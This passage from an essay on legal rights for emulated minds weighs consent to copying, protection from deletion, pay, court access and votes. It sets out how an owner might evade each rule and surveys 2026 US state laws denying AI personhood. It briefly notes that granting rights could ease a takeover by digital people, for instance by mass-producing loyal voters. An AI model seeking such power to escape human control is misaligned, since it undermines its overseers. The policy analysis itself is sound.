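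*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that digital people will have no legally protected rights by default. It makes a case for letting them own property, make contracts and sue humans, and suggests considering a right to leave certain conditions permanently. The table shows how these and other possible rights would limit an owner.

| Right | What the leader could no longer do | How it might evade the rule |
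|---|---|---|
| Consent to copying | Staff its projects with copies of an unwilling person | Copy someone who agrees to everything |
| Protection from deletion | Erase workers after an hour | Pause them indefinitely |
| Permanent exit | Keep restoring a copy who has asked not to come back | Destroy the record of her request |
| Pay and property | Keep everything a copy earns | Charge her the same amount for hardware |
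| Access to courts | Mistreat copies without consequences | Edit or delete the witness |
| Votes | Ignore the copies' wishes | Mass-produce loyal voters |

A rule against deleting copies would do the most to disrupt the use of short-lived ones. If a leader had room for 230 minds, storing all its hourly copies in full would fill 8.4 million 30-terabyte hard drives a year, although storing only what had changed in each copy would take far less space. Being stored might also be a poor substitute for being run. In a Gizmodo article, Sandberg asks when anyone should switch an emulation off, and the article also raises whether an emulation has a right to run in real time. Without that right, a leader could technically keep an emulation alive by running it at a millionth of human speed.

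Courts would also have to decide how to count copies. Kent asks whether running the same human life many times, identically, multiplies its value by the number of runs. Someone who answers no might think that deleting one of a thousand identical copies is only a minor wrong. But Kent's example assumes isolated emulations with identical experiences, whereas working copies would begin to differ as soon as they received different tasks.

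A right to resign would be of little use to an emulated worker while only one party could run emulations, because she could not run elsewhere without the software that gives the leader its monopoly. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might have to limit a copy's freedom to sell the intellectual property she embodies, because otherwise nobody would invest in training her. That limit would also protect the leader.

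Votes are the riskiest right to grant. The 2000 presidential election in Florida was decided by 537 votes, and a site like Colossus 2 could hold about 1,100 minds of the size Hanson assumed. If each scanned person had one vote, shared among all her copies, nobody could gain votes by making more copies. Bostrom and Shulman would allow the law to limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies even if they had the same moral status as anyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns more generally that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. Access to courts carries less of this danger, but an emulation can use it only if she can get a message out of the leader's computers, so somebody would still have to inspect those computers.

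### What the law covered in 2026

No legislature appears to have written a law specifically for emulations, but several American states have moved to exclude software from legal personhood. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) lists Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee as having such laws in force. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). AI systems were not legal persons in the United States anyway, so these laws mainly stop judges from recognising them as persons later.

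No court has decided whether an emulation counts as AI. Idaho's law also covers inanimate objects, so it might apply to the computer running an emulation even if a judge thought the emulation itself was not AI. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, a bill from the 2025–2026 session, is worded broadly enough to include emulations. It defines AI as any software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" and producing outputs by computational methods. Under the bill, an emulated person would be nonsentient for all legal purposes and could not marry, own property or direct a company. Any earnings would belong to whoever was responsible for running the emulation.

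The same bill would also restrain her owner by giving him duties to the public, though none to her. He would be responsible for harm she caused, could be negligent if he failed to supervise her, and would have to tell the authorities about any incident involving death, serious injury or major property damage.

AI Frontiers argues that broad exclusions are premature and that legislators could instead ban particular things, such as voting by AI. This seems a better approach for emulations too, because it would remove the reason to mass-produce voters and still leave room for emulations to have the right to sue and make contracts. If courts applied the four states' laws to emulations, those states would have to amend them to take this approach.

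Existing law gives more protection to the person whose brain the leader wants to scan. Killing someone to scan their brain would be a crime in most countries, even if they agreed to it, so a private leader would probably have to start with people who had already died and left permission. But European data protection law generally covers only living people, so it might not protect the file made from a dead person's brain.
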